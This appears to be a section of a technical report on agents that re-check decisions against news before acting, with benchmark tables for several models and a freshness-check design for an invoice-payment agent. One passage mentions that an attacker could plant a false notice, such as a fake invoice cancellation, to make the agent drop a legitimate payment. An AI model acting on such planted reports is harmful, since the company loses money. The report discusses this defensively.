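When the agent makes the decision, a model writes three to eight watch conditions to catch such news. Each describes an event that would spoil the plan and names what the plan depends on, such as the substation. Ordinary software compares every new notice with the open entries and attaches it to the three that match best. Just before the deadline, the model reads the attached notices and keeps or changes its choice.

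The accuracy of this arrangement depends on both the delivery of news and the model's judgment:

A = (1 − π)K + π[ρS + (1 − ρ)L].

Here π is the share of decisions that ought to change, and K is the share of the others that the model keeps. Among the decisions that ought to change, ρ is the share for which the decisive notice arrives. For these decisions, the model switches with probability S if the notice arrives and L if it does not.

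The researchers tested the ledger on 128 invented decisions, half of which should change. The table shows how often the final choice was right. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, wrote the watch conditions for all three models.

| How the software selected notices | Decisive notices delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notices | None | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
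| Match with the text of the decision | 62% | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Match with all background facts | 100% | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| Match with the watch conditions | 92% | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| Every notice | 100% | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

The 50% in the first row follows from the design, because the ledger keeps the original choice if no notice arrives. Once the decisive notice arrived, all three models switched in at least 90.6% of cases. But Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B also abandoned many good decisions because of irrelevant news. They did best with the watch conditions, which let little of that news through. Claude did about equally well with the watch conditions, all the background facts or every notice.

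In a separate test with 75 decisions, the notices named either the chosen option or something mentioned in its description. GPT-6.1 Sol was right in 36% of cases without notices, 98.7% when the software matched notices with the text of the decision, and 100% when the model received every notice.

Most of the remaining errors involved timing. When a disruption had ended before the planned activity began, Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B abandoned the plan every time, while Claude always kept it. A simple program that discarded notices about changes starting after the activity raised Qwen's accuracy in the 75-decision test from 85.3% to 92.0%, though this difference could be due to chance.

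All the data are synthetic. The notices are short and state exact times, whereas real news is longer and often vague about what it affects. The ledger also treats every notice as trustworthy, so an attacker could send a false report that a supplier's invoice had been cancelled, and the agent might drop a legitimate payment. In a company, a notice from an unconfirmed source should only trigger a new check.

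### A currency check for the invoice agent

Suppose the agent prepares the 8,400-euro payment on Tuesday, and the company sends its payments to the bank on Friday. For each decision step, the company can record who keeps the evidence current, when that person last verified it, when the evidence expires, and how old the verification may be at the time of payment. The limits in the table are invented.

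| Decision step | Evidence and its owner | Last verification | Expiry | Maximum age on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to pay | Account number in the supplier register, finance department | Last confirmation with the supplier | One year after confirmation | 50 days |
| How much | Invoice, purchasing department | Last comparison with the order and any credit notes | When the supplier corrects or cancels it | 7 days |
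| Whether approval is necessary | Payment policy, finance director | Last review | End date in the policy | 90 days |
| Whether to release the money | Approval, the manager who gave it | When the manager gave it | After one payment, or on withdrawal | 4 days |

The formula for the freshness ceiling can help set these limits. If a fact must hold with probability p, the last check can be at most −ln(p)/λ old. Suppose a supplier changes its bank account once every 1,000 days on average (λ = 0.001 per day). The limit is then about 51 days for a probability of 95% and ten days for 99%. At the ten-day limit, the finance department would have to contact every supplier about three times a month, so the company might reserve it for large payments.

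The agent's copy of the register can also go out of date. Reading the register again on Friday takes a moment and catches every change the finance department has entered since Tuesday. It doesn't catch a change that the supplier never reported, because the register itself would be wrong. The agent should read the register again before every payment, and the finance department should confirm the accounts with suppliers on its own schedule.

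Just before the payment, the host program runs the check:

```
for each piece of evidence the payment depends on:
    read it again from its owner's system
    if that system does not respond:
        hold the payment
    if it has expired, or its verification is too old:
        hold the payment and ask the owner to verify it
    if its value has changed since the decision:
        cancel the planned payment and decide again
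if nothing has failed:
    pay, and mark the approval as used
```

The host program should do this itself rather than leave it to the model, since models may follow outdated information even when they recognise it as outdated. For the same reason as in the support-ticket scenario, the program should not reuse the result of Tuesday's check. It should also check whether the policy applies on the date of payment. A lower approval limit applies to Friday's payment if it takes effect on Thursday, but not if it takes effect the following Monday.

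The dates must come from the owner's system, not from the text of a document. A forger can give a policy any end date, and Ahmed and colleagues' ranking by recency failed completely when the dates were wrong. If a document has no owner or no recorded verification, the agent can still mention it to the clerk, with its date, but should not base a payment on it.

When the check fails, the agent must not use the old value. If the register contains a new account number on Friday, the agent should prepare a new payment and request new approval, because the manager approved only the old account. If the register is unavailable, the agent should tell the clerk which evidence it could not confirm, who owns it and when the invoice is due. A late payment may cost the company a fee, so a person with authority over the payment should decide whether to wait or to confirm the account by telephone.
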